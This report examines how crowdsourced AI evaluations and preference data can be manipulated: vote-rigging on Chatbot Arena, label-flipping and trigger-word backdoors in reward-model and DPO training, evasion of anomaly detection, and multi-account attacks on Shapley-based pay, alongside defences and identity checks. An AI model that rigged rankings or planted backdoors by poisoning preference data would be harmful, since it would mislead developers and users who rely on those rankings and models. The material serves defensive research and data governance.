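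Moving the second-placed model into first place took 696 fake votes, and moving the fifth-placed model into first took 3,127. The second-placed model rarely appeared, so the attacker had to request about 45,000 pairs of answers to cast those 696 votes. Models near the bottom of the ranking were easier to move because they had received fewer votes. The model in 129th place rose four places with 381 fake votes.

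Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used the comparisons that the first team's attacker had skipped. The Bradley–Terry model calculates all the scores together, so a vote on any pair can affect every model's score. In the earlier example with three answers, A scored 1, B scored 0 and C scored −1 after 100 votes on A and B and 100 on B and C. Adding 100 fake votes for B over C raises B's lead over C from 1 point to about 1.9, and A's lead over C from 2 points to about 2.9, although nobody has cast a new vote on A.

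An attacker who exploits this can use nearly every comparison the site offers. Min and colleagues conclude that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, compared with roughly a thousand in the other study. The real difference is larger, because Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker takes part in, while the other study's thousand votes required tens of thousands of requests.

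But hundreds of votes probably wouldn't be enough to take first place. The models that Min and colleagues promoted in their main tests started at about 92nd out of 129 on average, where moving up takes few votes. Most of their experiments also used far more votes. With 20,000, their method raised a model by about ten places, while voting only on the target raised it by four. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gains by only about one place.

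### How defences raise the price

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences and wrote down what an attack would cost:

total cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + cost of learning to recognise the model

Without any defences, one account is enough to change the result, and each action costs almost nothing. The main cost is learning to recognise the model, an estimated $440.

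Login and rate limits work best together. If the site requires a login but doesn't limit votes, the attacker needs only one account. If it limits each account to 100 requests but accounts are free, the attacker can open 450 of them to make 45,000 requests. With both defences, the attacker has to pay for 450 accounts. A login adds little work for honest users, since most already have an email address or phone number, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

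Bot checks such as CAPTCHAs raise the price of each action. Another option is to ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per action, or around $99,000 for 45,000 requests. But an attacker might not have to pay this each time, because Min and colleagues trained a program that could usually recognise models from their answers to new prompts as well.

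Anomaly detection looks for users whose votes look unusual. It caught simulated attackers who favoured one model and otherwise voted at random, but it did much worse against those who otherwise voted in line with the public ranking. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, mixing in some ordinary votes lowered the detection rate to about 20% while reducing the attacker's gain by less than 15%. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that publishing slightly inaccurate scores could expose attackers who copied them, but this also makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

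Min and colleagues also tried throwing out individual votes that contradicted the models' past results. Even the strictest version of this filter only reduced the attackers' gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. With value judgments, a filter like this would also remove sincere minority views.

None of this stops an attacker with enough money to hire many real users to vote as instructed, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. The site's developers added a note to the paper saying they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, but this doesn't rule out attempts that went unnoticed.

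### Arena in 2026

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published before the site was renamed Arena, listed defences including bot checks, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, detection of malicious users and a delay before publishing results so that staff could deal with problems by hand. An optional login was still only planned. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists later changes. In September 2025, the site began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. In January 2026, it started applying its filters more consistently, which barely changed the rankings.

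The site has also become much bigger. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. An attack hasn't become proportionally harder, because its difficulty depends on how many votes concern the target and its close rivals, and the votes are spread over many models and several leaderboards. New models are the easiest to move up or down the rankings. The 2025 policy called for 3,000 votes before a model's rank counted as settled, or fewer if the result was already clear. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require at least 1,000, and usually more.

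Those rules no longer list any security measures, and Arena invites people in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like. The site may well have kept its defences and stopped advertising them. In 2025 it also promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but it now promises only a fraction. Sharing fewer votes could limit attacks. In Min and colleagues' most realistic simulation, attackers with the full voting history gained about five places on average, compared with three for those who could see only the published scores. But outsiders need the same history to check whether a ranking depends on two odd votes.

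Arena now shows a range next to each model's rank, with the best and worst positions that its margin of error allows, which should make small attacks less rewarding. If a few dozen fake votes swap two nearly tied models, their ranges will still overlap. A careful reader will see a tie, but someone who only looks at the top of the list won't.

### Random mistakes and coordinated ones in training data

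Leaderboard votes can also end up in training data. In October, Arena (2026) described using 5 million of its users' votes to train image generators, one of which reached second place on the site's own leaderboard.

How much damage a few bad judgments can do in training depends largely on whether they all favour the same option. Suppose 20 of 100 contributors are unreliable, and the honest ones prefer A by 52% to 48%. If the 20 choose at random, A's expected share falls to 51.6%, and A still leads. If all 20 choose B, A's expected share falls to 41.6%, and the training data favours B.

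Random mistakes can still affect a close contest. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of Chatbot Arena votes with random ones moved two models up to five places. That meant replacing thousands of votes, whereas flipping three well-chosen votes was enough to change which model ranked first.

Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two small reward models on a public set of human comparisons after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of them. Halving the gap between the models' scores for preferred and rejected answers required swapping 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

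Simple arithmetic predicts a similar result. If random errors swap a fraction s of the labels, a 73% majority becomes 0.73(1 − s) + 0.27s. With 20% of labels swapped, the majority is still 64%, and the gap in scores falls from 1 to about 0.57. The same option keeps its majority until half the labels are swapped.

However, random error can also bias the model. When the researchers swapped half the labels, which removed all information about people's preferences, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with clean data. A collector with very noisy data may therefore end up with a model that rewards a trait nobody asked for.

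### How much bad data a deliberate attack needs

Deliberate attacks can work with much less. *SAFER* (2025), a paper about inspecting reward models, summarises two earlier experiments:

- Adding 0.5% of bad comparisons planted a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase sets off.
- Flipping 0.3% of the labels, chosen for their effect, was enough to manipulate a model and get past conventional defences.

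The backdoor experiment used direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF has the same weakness. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which a dishonest labeller flips preferences so that the chatbot writes unusually long answers whenever a prompt starts with a trigger word. It also describes PoisonBench, a set of tests in which the effect of poisoning grew with the logarithm of the share of bad data. Raising that share from 1% to 2% would therefore do about as much damage as raising it from 2% to 4%, so the first bad comparisons do the most damage.

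In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 0.3% is 300. One labeller in a team of twenty who divide the work evenly would supply 5,000. But a dishonest labeller can only falsify the comparisons they receive, while the attacker in the flipping experiment could choose which labels in the dataset to change. One labeller therefore can't necessarily make a chatbot do whatever they like. Planting a backdoor also requires prompts that contain the trigger. Labellers will rarely see one if the collector writes the prompts, but users of a site like Arena write their own and can include the trigger.

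Fake accounts can add judgments but not flip anyone else's, and adding seems to be much less efficient than flipping. According to a theoretical analysis cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), misleading a model by adding comparisons may take a large number of them. The paper also notes that a comparison's effect on the trained model is indirect and hard to predict. On a leaderboard, by contrast, attackers can calculate roughly what each vote will do.

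Developers can remove suspicious comparisons before training, and *SAFER* lists several methods for doing so. Other methods change the training itself so that the model depends less on any one label. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) separates deliberate attacks from random noise, and the earlier methods it lists for models trained on a fixed set of comparisons deal mainly with noise. Random errors shrink the gap between two answers in a predictable way, so a method designed for them can restore it. If attackers have reversed the majority on one subject, such a method can't detect the reversal and may only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

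The share of bad data in a whole dataset of value judgments may be a poor guide to whether fake votes can change a result. Suppose only 200 of 100,000 comparisons are about assisted dying, and honest contributors split 104 to 96 over whether the model should discuss it frankly. Nine fake judgments for the minority side would reverse that majority while making up less than 0.01% of the data. A reward model also learns from comparisons on related subjects, so nine might not be enough to change its behaviour. Still, the subjects on which people are most evenly divided take the fewest fake votes to reverse, and a filter for unusual votes would catch few of the fakes, since nearly half of the honest contributors gave the same answer.

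## How can contributors be credited and their judgments traced?

A collector looking for fake judgments like the nine about assisted dying needs good provenance records. Crediting contributors requires much of the same information, since nobody can pay or thank people without knowing what they contributed.

### What a good record holds

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for anyone who builds a dataset from online workers' judgments. The questions cover the exact instructions, the pay, how the builder chose contributors, how individual answers relate to the published labels, and whether contributors can withdraw. The paper's reason for asking them is that people's backgrounds affect their judgments, and a dataset of majority answers can hide these differences.

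PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbots, answers most of these questions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes how 1,500 people recruited through Prolific held 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models, many of them about moral or political controversies. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100.

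| What to record | What PRISM holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A stable pseudonym | An ID for each participant | Finding everything one person submitted |
| Individual judgments | Every score, with the prompt, the answer and the model's name | Combining the judgments in a different way |
| Background | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, country and a self-written description of values | Seeing whose views are missing |
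| Instructions | The wording of the tasks and the consent form | Checking whether the wording favoured some answers |
| Pay and conditions | £9 an hour, the dates, and two cyberattacks that interrupted some sessions | Judging whether the conditions affected the replies |
| Later changes | Flags for language, personal details and harmful content, with the text left as it was | Telling the contributor's words from the collector's changes |

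Because PRISM includes individual scores, anyone can regroup them. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by everyone's scores and then by those of particular groups. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those from the US.

In OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations for training chatbots, several people ranked the answers to each prompt, and the project released a merged ranking (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). A merged ranking is convenient for training, but nobody can use it to remove a suspicious account's votes and recalculate the result.

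A good record also covers what the collector excluded. Díaz and colleagues imagine a dataset of offensive tweets whose creators drop any worker who doesn't rate certain tweets as toxic. Dropping them may be sensible, but the remaining workers will agree with one another more than the original group did, and users of the dataset need to know why. OpenAssistant published the messages it had filtered out as spam in a separate file, so outsiders can check the filter. A collector can also sign records cryptographically, as the AI comparison site Yupp has done, to make later tampering detectable.

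### Finding bad contributors and honouring withdrawals

If each contributor keeps a stable pseudonym, a collector who finds one bad judgment can check everything else from the same account. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a volunteer project that collected 204,114 prompts and answers in 65 languages. One volunteer misunderstood the format and made 3,684 contributions in which the prompt was a passage of text and the answer was the next part of the passage. Without account records, someone would have had to find these one at a time.

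OpenAssistant's moderators can delete all of a user's messages at once. The platform keeps the deleted messages but leaves them out of the training data. Moderators also have a "Trollboard", which ranks users by the reports, down-votes and negative labels they receive. Kilcher and colleagues call it effective, but on questions of value, such a ranking could also draw attention to people whose opinions are merely unpopular.

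Individual records also let a collector look for accounts that agree suspiciously often. Suppose contributors split 52–48 on each of 20 unrelated questions. Two people who answer independently have about a one in a million chance of agreeing on all 20. But 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, so the collector would find at least one perfect match about 40% of the time even if everyone were honest. Real opinions are also correlated (someone's view of abortion helps predict their view of assisted dying), which makes innocent matches much more common. A match justifies a closer look at login times or devices, but it doesn't prove fraud. PRISM's researchers couldn't have compared internet addresses, because they had promised participants not to collect them.

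Withdrawal depends on records too. PRISM's consent form gave participants 14 days to withdraw their data. The terms published with the dataset go further, committing the researchers to remove a person's entries within 30 days of verifying their identity. The researchers can only do this if they can match the person to a pseudonym, so a collector who destroys that link to protect contributors also prevents them from withdrawing. Deleting the entries doesn't remove copies that other people have downloaded or change models they have already trained.

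### Identifying people by their opinions

PRISM's conversations cover abortion, religion, immigration, disputes at work and intimate relationships. Each participant's pseudonym hides their name but links their views on these subjects to their age, ethnicity, religion and birthplace. Someone who recognised a participant from one conversation could read all of that participant's other conversations.

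Kirk and colleagues used a program to search the texts for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 texts written by participants, and the researchers read all of them and found no personal details. This kind of search can't detect a combination of ordinary facts that fits only one person. In Aya, for example, Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan each had a single registered user, so publishing each contributor's country would have singled out those four. PRISM's terms forbid users to identify participants, which may deter researchers but probably not a hostile employer or government. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of identification remains.

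Every way of reducing the risk makes the record less useful:

- **Separating answers from backgrounds.** The creators of the imaginary tweet dataset do this. But if nobody can link the two, nobody can check whether the majority regularly outvotes a particular group.
- **Using a new pseudonym for each topic.** This prevents anyone from building a profile of a person's views, but it also hides accounts that vote together on many topics.
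- **Publishing only part of the record.** Outsiders then have to trust the collector's own checks, as they do with Arena's votes.

For sensitive questions, the best compromise is probably a full private record that an independent auditor can inspect, with a reduced version for everyone else. Contributors would still have to trust the auditor, and a leak would expose the full record.

### Pay, names and licences

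Pay is the simplest form of credit, and it can go to a pseudonymous account. PRISM's participants earned about £10.50 for an average of 70 minutes. Other workers are paid less reliably. Díaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 94% of online workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid for it, and note that some platforms let customers keep the work they reject. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the AI training platform Outlier and its competitors. According to the article, Outlier mostly doesn't pay for time spent in training and meetings, so a record that gives only the hourly rate can overstate what people earned.

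Few contributors become authors. The Aya paper has 33 authors, while the project had 2,997 registered users. The project's documentation also names the most active contributors. OpenAssistant keeps a public list of volunteers who have chosen to appear by name. This suits value judgments well, because the collector can thank people publicly without showing who gave which judgment, as long as it keeps the names separate from the pseudonyms.

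Licences that require attribution don't necessarily get contributors credited. PRISM applies one such licence, CC BY, to the texts its participants wrote, but its suggested citation names the twelve researchers and none of the 1,500 participants. The licence terms also don't mention the participants' scores. A bare choice of A over B is probably too slight for copyright to protect, and if so, a licence couldn't require anyone to credit it.

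### What Aya and OpenAssistant learned about points

Both volunteer projects relied on points and leaderboards. Aya initially gave two points for an original example and up to three for rating and improving an existing one. Volunteers who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions earned certificates and clothing, and a program on the project's chat server listed each day's top ten. The organisers couldn't distribute physical rewards fairly. They had no way to send parcels to Somalia or Yemen, and sending a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost about $294.

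Points for quantity can encourage careless work, so halfway through the project the organisers introduced a score that also depended on reviews by other volunteers:

Aya Score = w₁ × (number of examples edited) + w₂ × (number of original examples)

Here w₁ is the average rating of the volunteer's edits minus 3, or zero if that is negative. Reviewers rated edits from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no noticeable improvement, so edits that averaged 3 or less added nothing to the score, however many there were. The weight w₂ is the share of the volunteer's reviewed originals that received positive feedback. Someone with 200 edits rated 4.5 on average and 100 originals with 75% approval would score 1.5 × 200 + 0.75 × 100 = 375.

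After the change, volunteers submitted more work and wrote longer answers. The score may not have caused the increase, because Singh and colleagues had no comparison group and volunteers joined and left throughout the project. The guidelines also told people to expand short answers. Length is a poor measure of quality, since the correlation between an example's length and its approval rate was only 0.27. At most, the increase is evidence that volunteers did more of what the organisers had asked for.

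OpenAssistant holds back many of a volunteer's points until other users have judged the work. Volunteers earn more points if others rank their reply highly, and can lose points if others mark it as spam. This is a reasonable way to reward a clear explanation of photosynthesis, but for a judgment about euthanasia it would reward people for guessing what the majority thinks.

Fake accounts can also exploit review by other users. In Aya, a person with a second account could use it to rate their own edits 5 and raise w₁. OpenAssistant automatically removes messages that several users have flagged as spam, so someone with several accounts could delete other people's work. Neither paper reports that anyone did either, although Kilcher and colleagues say that some users may have entered data automatically.

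A few people did much of the work in both projects. In 12 of Aya's languages, the five most active volunteers supplied every example, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person supplied them all. Letting volunteers contribute as much as they like encourages this, and leaderboards may too. Either way, a public total of thousands of value judgments may represent the opinions of very few people.

### Paying for measured effect

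A collector could instead pay people according to how much their judgments improve the model. The usual method is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Imagine that contributors arrive one at a time in random order. Each person's credit is the improvement when they arrive, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

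The sum covers every group S that doesn't include contributor i. There are n contributors, |S| is the number of people in S, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on that group's data. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The part with exclamation marks is the chance that exactly the people in S arrive before i.

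For preference data, v could be a reward model's accuracy at predicting comparisons left out of its training, minus the 50% expected from guessing. Suppose Ann's judgments alone produce a model that is 60% accurate, Ben's alone produce one that is 58% accurate, and together they produce one that is 64% accurate. Ann adds 10 points if she comes first and 6 if she comes second, so her credit is the average, 8. Ben adds 8 or 4, so his credit is 6, and the two credits add up to the full 14 points.

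Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of contributors grows. With 20 contributors there are more than a million possible groups, and each needs its own trained model, so researchers average over a random sample of groups instead.

A harder problem for value judgments is who supplies the comparisons used for testing. If 73% of the people in the test set prefer A, a contributor who sincerely prefers B will make the model less accurate and may receive negative credit. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a market for training data in which one supplier submitted some wrong labels. Under the Shapley value, that supplier earned 57% of what an honest one would have. A payment rule should pay less for wrong labels when there are right answers, but this one could not distinguish a sincere dissenter's judgments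 from wrong labels.

### How a second account earns more

Suppose Ann and Ben have identical data, worth 1 whether the collector has one copy or both. Whoever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each is equally likely to come first, so each receives 1/2. If Ben opens a second account and submits the same data again, each of the three accounts receives 1/3, so Ben's total rises to 2/3 and Ann's share falls to 1/3. With k accounts, Ben receives k/(k + 1), which is 90% of the money if he has nine.

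The problem extends beyond perfect copies. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that, under the Shapley value, people who submit their data twice never lose and may gain if copies add no value and new data adds less the more data there already is. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) tests this on a program that recognises the digits 0, 2 and 8. One party had data on 0 and 8, and the other had data on 2 and 8. As the second party added up to four copies under new names, its combined share rose and the honest party's fell.

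People can also gain by splitting their data across accounts, without copying anything. Suppose Ben has compared answer A with B and B with C, while Ann has compared C with D. The collector wants to know how A compares with D, which takes all three comparisons. Ann and Ben are both essential, so each receives 1/2. If Ben submits his two comparisons from different accounts, all three accounts are essential and he again receives 2/3. Burnat and Davidson give a general formula. When n people are all essential and one of them splits their data across k essential accounts, that person's share increases by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). With ten people and three accounts, the share is 2.5 times as high.

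A payment rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using several accounts. Burnat and Davidson prove that no false-name-proof rule can always pay every account its exact Shapley value.

### Repairs that resist copying

Burnat and Davidson's own remedy is to group submissions that look like copies, keep a representative of each group, and calculate credit for groups rather than accounts. In their simulated market, a supplier who copied data across several accounts earned 1.74 times the honest amount under the ordinary Shapley value, but only 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping did not reduce the earnings of a supplier who split different data among three accounts. That supplier earned 1.60 times the honest amount without grouping and 1.61 times with it.

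The method also depends on how similar two submissions must be to count as copies. If the cut-off is too strict, the system misses reworded copies. If it is too loose, the system groups honest people with the attacker. Dividing the group's pay equally among its accounts then rewards whoever has the most accounts. In a test with many such mistakes, the attacker earned 2.46 times the honest amount, which was worse than having no protection.

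For pairwise comparisons, treating identical judgments as copies could destroy the result. If 73 people choose A and 27 choose B, the system would reduce them to one vote each. With value judgments, the number of people who agree is much of what the collector wants to know, so the evidence of copying has to come from the accounts. Burnat and Davidson likewise conclude that identical submissions can't show whether two accounts have the same owner. They suggest linking accounts, comparing behaviour and checking identities.

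Other repairs change the formula:

- **The Banzhaf value** gives every possible group equal weight. When Ann and Ben have identical data, each receives 1/2. If Ben opens a second account, each account receives 1/4, so Ben still has 1/2 and gains nothing. A third account would reduce his total to 3/8. But Ann's share has also fallen to 1/4, and a quarter of the money is left over. If the collector shares out the remainder in proportion, Ben is back to 2/3.
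- **Volume-based valuation**, which *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes, rewards data for being diverse, so exact copies earn nothing extra. Burnat and Davidson point out that it doesn't deal with splitting or paraphrasing. It would also undervalue people who sincerely share a common opinion.
- **A different measure of value** worked in the experiment with digits. When the researchers replaced accuracy with their own measure, the copier's combined payment stayed equal to the honest party's. The price is that people no longer receive credit for the accuracy they add.

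Making accounts costly discourages people from opening extra ones with any of these formulas. Under the ordinary Shapley value, Ben's second account earns him an extra 1/6 of the money, his third 1/12 and his fourth 1/20. He will open only one extra account if each new one costs him a tenth of the total, and none if it costs a fifth. A collector could also require a deposit or a biometric check for each account, but honest contributors would have to go through it too.

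## How can a collector check that one account is one person?

A check at sign-up can support three different claims: that a human is present, that this human has no other account in the system, and that they are who they say they are. To count each person once, a collector of value judgments needs the first two. Unlike a bank, the collector mostly doesn't need to know people's names, since people can give honest opinions under any name. The claims are easy to confuse because the checks that companies sell tend to establish a name, and a verified name can be mistaken for proof of the other two.

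The table compares the main checks, including personhood credentials, which are digital passes that show their holder is a distinct person without revealing who they are.

| Check | Human present? | No other account? | Who they say they are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | No |
| Payment card | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Identity document and face match | Yes, unless the images are fake | Only if the collector compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled | Yes, unless the document is false |
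| Iris scan | Yes, at the moment of the scan | Yes, apart from errors | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes, when the person enrolled | One account per issuer | No |
| Simultaneous event in person | Yes | Yes, until the next event | No |

### Phone numbers and payment cards

A phone check takes a few seconds. The collector texts a code to a number the contributor provides, and the contributor types it in. This shows that whoever is signing up can read messages sent to that number, but not that they are human or have only one account. Software can acquire virtual numbers and read the codes automatically, and anyone can buy more numbers.

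Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, conclude that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys are too easy to collect to show that two accounts belong to different people. The size of the underground trade in registering accounts is poorly known, and the estimate they cite for 2022 ranges from $4.8 million to $128.1 million a year.

Payment cards have the same weakness, since one person can obtain many virtual cards. Charging a fee for each account makes cheating more expensive, but a fee too small to deter an organised cheat can still keep out contributors on low incomes. Ford rules out phone numbers, internet addresses and credit cards as a basis for equal votes because wealthier people can buy more of them.

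Cheap checks can still stop people who put little effort into cheating. If each account needed its own phone number and numbers cost $1 each, the 450 accounts in the leaderboard attack described earlier would cost $450. That might deter a bored student, but not a company that wants its model ranked first.

### Identity documents and faces

For a document check, the contributor photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie or short video. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, tries to confirm that the face belongs to a live person, and compares the face with the photo on the document. If all three checks pass, the collector has a name and good reason to think that the person with that name was in front of the camera.

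After checking someone's identity document, the collector still doesn't know whether that person has another account. Someone with a passport and a driving licence could pass the check once with each. To prevent this, the collector has to keep everyone's details or face images and compare each newcomer's with them. Keeping only a scrambled version of the document number is better for privacy and catches people who use the same document twice, but not those who use two different ones.

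Photographs are also getting easier to fake. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could already produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a licence, and that cheats could buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. Many passports now contain a chip that a phone can read, with the holder's details and a digital signature from the government. The chip makes the passport very hard to alter, but the collector still needs a face match to know who is holding it. In the United States, remote checks often rely on a photograph of an ID card, and even a paid service that checks licences against official records doesn't compare the face with the photo on file.

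A genuine document can carry a false identity too. Ford points out that a determined fraudster may need only one official who is careless or takes a bribe. Requiring documents also excludes the people who have none, about 850 million according to Adler and colleagues.

### The complaints against Outlier

Outlier, which Scale AI runs, checks its contractors' documents and faces more than once. A single check at sign-up wouldn't show who was using the account a month later. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training.

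Outlier may collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, and may keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last contact, according to a summary of its March 2026 privacy policy in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). A specialist firm, Persona, verifies contributors. Persona also has critics outside AI training. *Wer dein Gesicht scannt, wenn du dich online verifizierst* (Vorkul, 2026) reports that its checks go far beyond confirming a person's identity.

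On 27 October 2026, noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that Scale has no main base in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead. Each complaint concerns an individual worker, and together they make three allegations:

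- Advertising and analytics tools, including some from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, tracked contributors while they worked.
- Contributors had to go through repeated biometric checks.
- Scale did not answer contributors' requests for their own data.

noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* describes the biometric checks as invasive and says that workers have to go through them to earn money. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. In early November, no regulator had found that Scale did anything wrong.

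Only the biometric checks help much in showing whether an account is one person. Advertising trackers don't help, so regulators could object to the trackers and still accept the face scans.

Consent may be the harder issue for Scale. Under the GDPR, people must give consent freely, and a contributor who refuses a check may lose paid work. Scale also has a separate tool that photographs contributors' screens about once a minute on some projects. Its notice for that tool relies on "legitimate interests" instead of consent, a legal basis that requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Legitimate interests alone aren't enough for face scans, because the GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data that identifies people.

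### Iris scans and World ID

A face match compares one face with one document. To show that someone is new to the system, a biometric check has to compare them with everyone who has already joined. World ID does this with eyes. It comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, a project whose main developer is Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. (Humanity Protocol, a rival project, scans palms.)

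To get a World ID, a person visits a device called an Orb, which photographs their eyes and checks that they are alive. Software turns the pattern of each iris into a code and compares it with the codes of earlier users. If there is no match, the person receives a credential on their phone. Nobody needs to see a passport or learn a name, so the scan supports the claims that a person is present and unique but does not establish who they are.

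Biometric checks produce more false matches when everyone must be compared with everyone else. Ford puts the false match rate of good biometric tests at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. That is low enough for unlocking a phone, which takes only one or a few comparisons. But Aadhaar, India's identity system, has more than a billion people, so even at 1 in 100,000, a newcomer's iris would match about 10,000 others by chance. Even a collector with only 10,000 contributors would have to compare about 50 million pairs, which would produce about 500 false matches at the same rate.

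Systems can avoid most false matches by requiring several features to match. Aadhaar uses ten fingerprints and two irises. But this also makes cheating easier. A fraudster with access to a registration device could submit one real thumbprint and computer-generated patterns for everything else. The new account would have too little in common with the fraudster's real account to count as a duplicate, and the fraudster could still unlock it with that thumb.

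Some people can't use biometrics because of injuries, and manual work can wear fingerprints away. Users also have to reach a scanner and trust it. World has published the Orb's designs, but as Adler and colleagues note, publishing them doesn't fully show that a particular device is safe. A leak can have lifelong consequences because people can't replace their irises. World says it splits iris codes into encrypted fragments that separate organisations hold.

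World has also given people its own cryptocurrency for joining, and several authorities have objected. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority banned the company from offering cryptocurrency or any other payment for iris scans, reasoning that payment can interfere with free consent, especially when people are vulnerable. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country, partly because the project had used an inducement to get consent. The Philippine privacy commission raised a similar objection in October 2025, when it ordered the company to stop collecting data.

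These decisions concern payment for the scan itself. The situation is somewhat different when a collector requires a scan first but pays for the judgments, because the money is for work. But someone who needs the money may find it just as hard to refuse the scan.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose that an issuer, such as a government, charity or company, should check each person once and give them a credential that works at many services. A contributor to five projects would then not have to show a passport or have their eyes scanned for each one. The issuer can check documents or biometrics, or rely on other people to vouch for the person. The services learn only that the issuer believes this is a real person to whom it has given no other credential.

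One way to build such a system works as follows:

1. The person's phone creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on the phone and a public key.
2. The issuer checks the person and adds their public key to a list of valid keys. If it used a passport, it records that somebody has enrolled with that passport, but not which key they received.
3. When the person joins a service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics that convinces the service that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the phone holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list.
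4. The phone also sends a number called a nullifier, which it calculates from the private key and the name of the service: nullifier = H(private key, service name). H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The proof confirms that the phone used the same private key.
5. The service stores the nullifier and refuses to open a second account with it.

Suppose Maria joins a video-rating project and gets the nullifier 4183 (real ones are much longer). If she tries to open another account there, her phone produces 4183 again, and the project turns her away. A survey company has a different name, so her phone produces a different number there, say 9026. If the two services compare their records, they find no number in common. They also can't find her by checking each entry on the public list, because calculating her nullifier requires her private key. The issuer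 can't do it either, even if it secretly recorded her public key.

A collector could also use a survey's name in the formula instead of its own. Maria would then have a new pseudonym for each survey but could still answer each one only once.

Services may still be able to link Maria's accounts through her email address, browser or payment details, or through what she writes. The credential also doesn't show that Maria is the one answering. She could lend someone her phone or let an AI agent fill in the survey.

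If Maria loses the phone that holds her credential, an issuer that doesn't know which key is hers can't cancel it. Short expiry dates limit the damage. But a new private key produces new nullifiers, so a service might mistake a returning contributor for a new one. To prevent this, the issuer has to keep more information about the people it enrols.

Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who takes part online. But a collector who accepts credentials from three issuers may let one person open three accounts. In the earlier example of a 520–480 vote, 21 of the 480 people who preferred B could reverse the result by each voting from three accounts. That is still much better than letting one person open a thousand accounts, but it may not be enough for a close vote.

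By late 2026, the parts of such a system exist, but few services require them. World ID, probably the largest example, had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025, according to its own count. British Columbia has issued a digital "Person Credential", and EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. A wallet doesn't automatically give people this kind of privacy. If it shows every service the same signed document, the services can use the signature to link a person's accounts. None of the collectors discussed so far describes using a personhood credential to screen contributors.

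### Why the timing of a check matters

Some checks ask newcomers to join a video call or solve puzzles at a time that suits them. Ford argues that one person can pass such checks repeatedly, the same weakness Douceur found in testing newcomers one after another. If a call takes 20 minutes and the result lasts a year, a person who spent 2,000 hours a year on calls could keep 6,000 accounts verified. Making the result expire every month would reduce this to 500, but honest contributors would have to make twelve calls a year.

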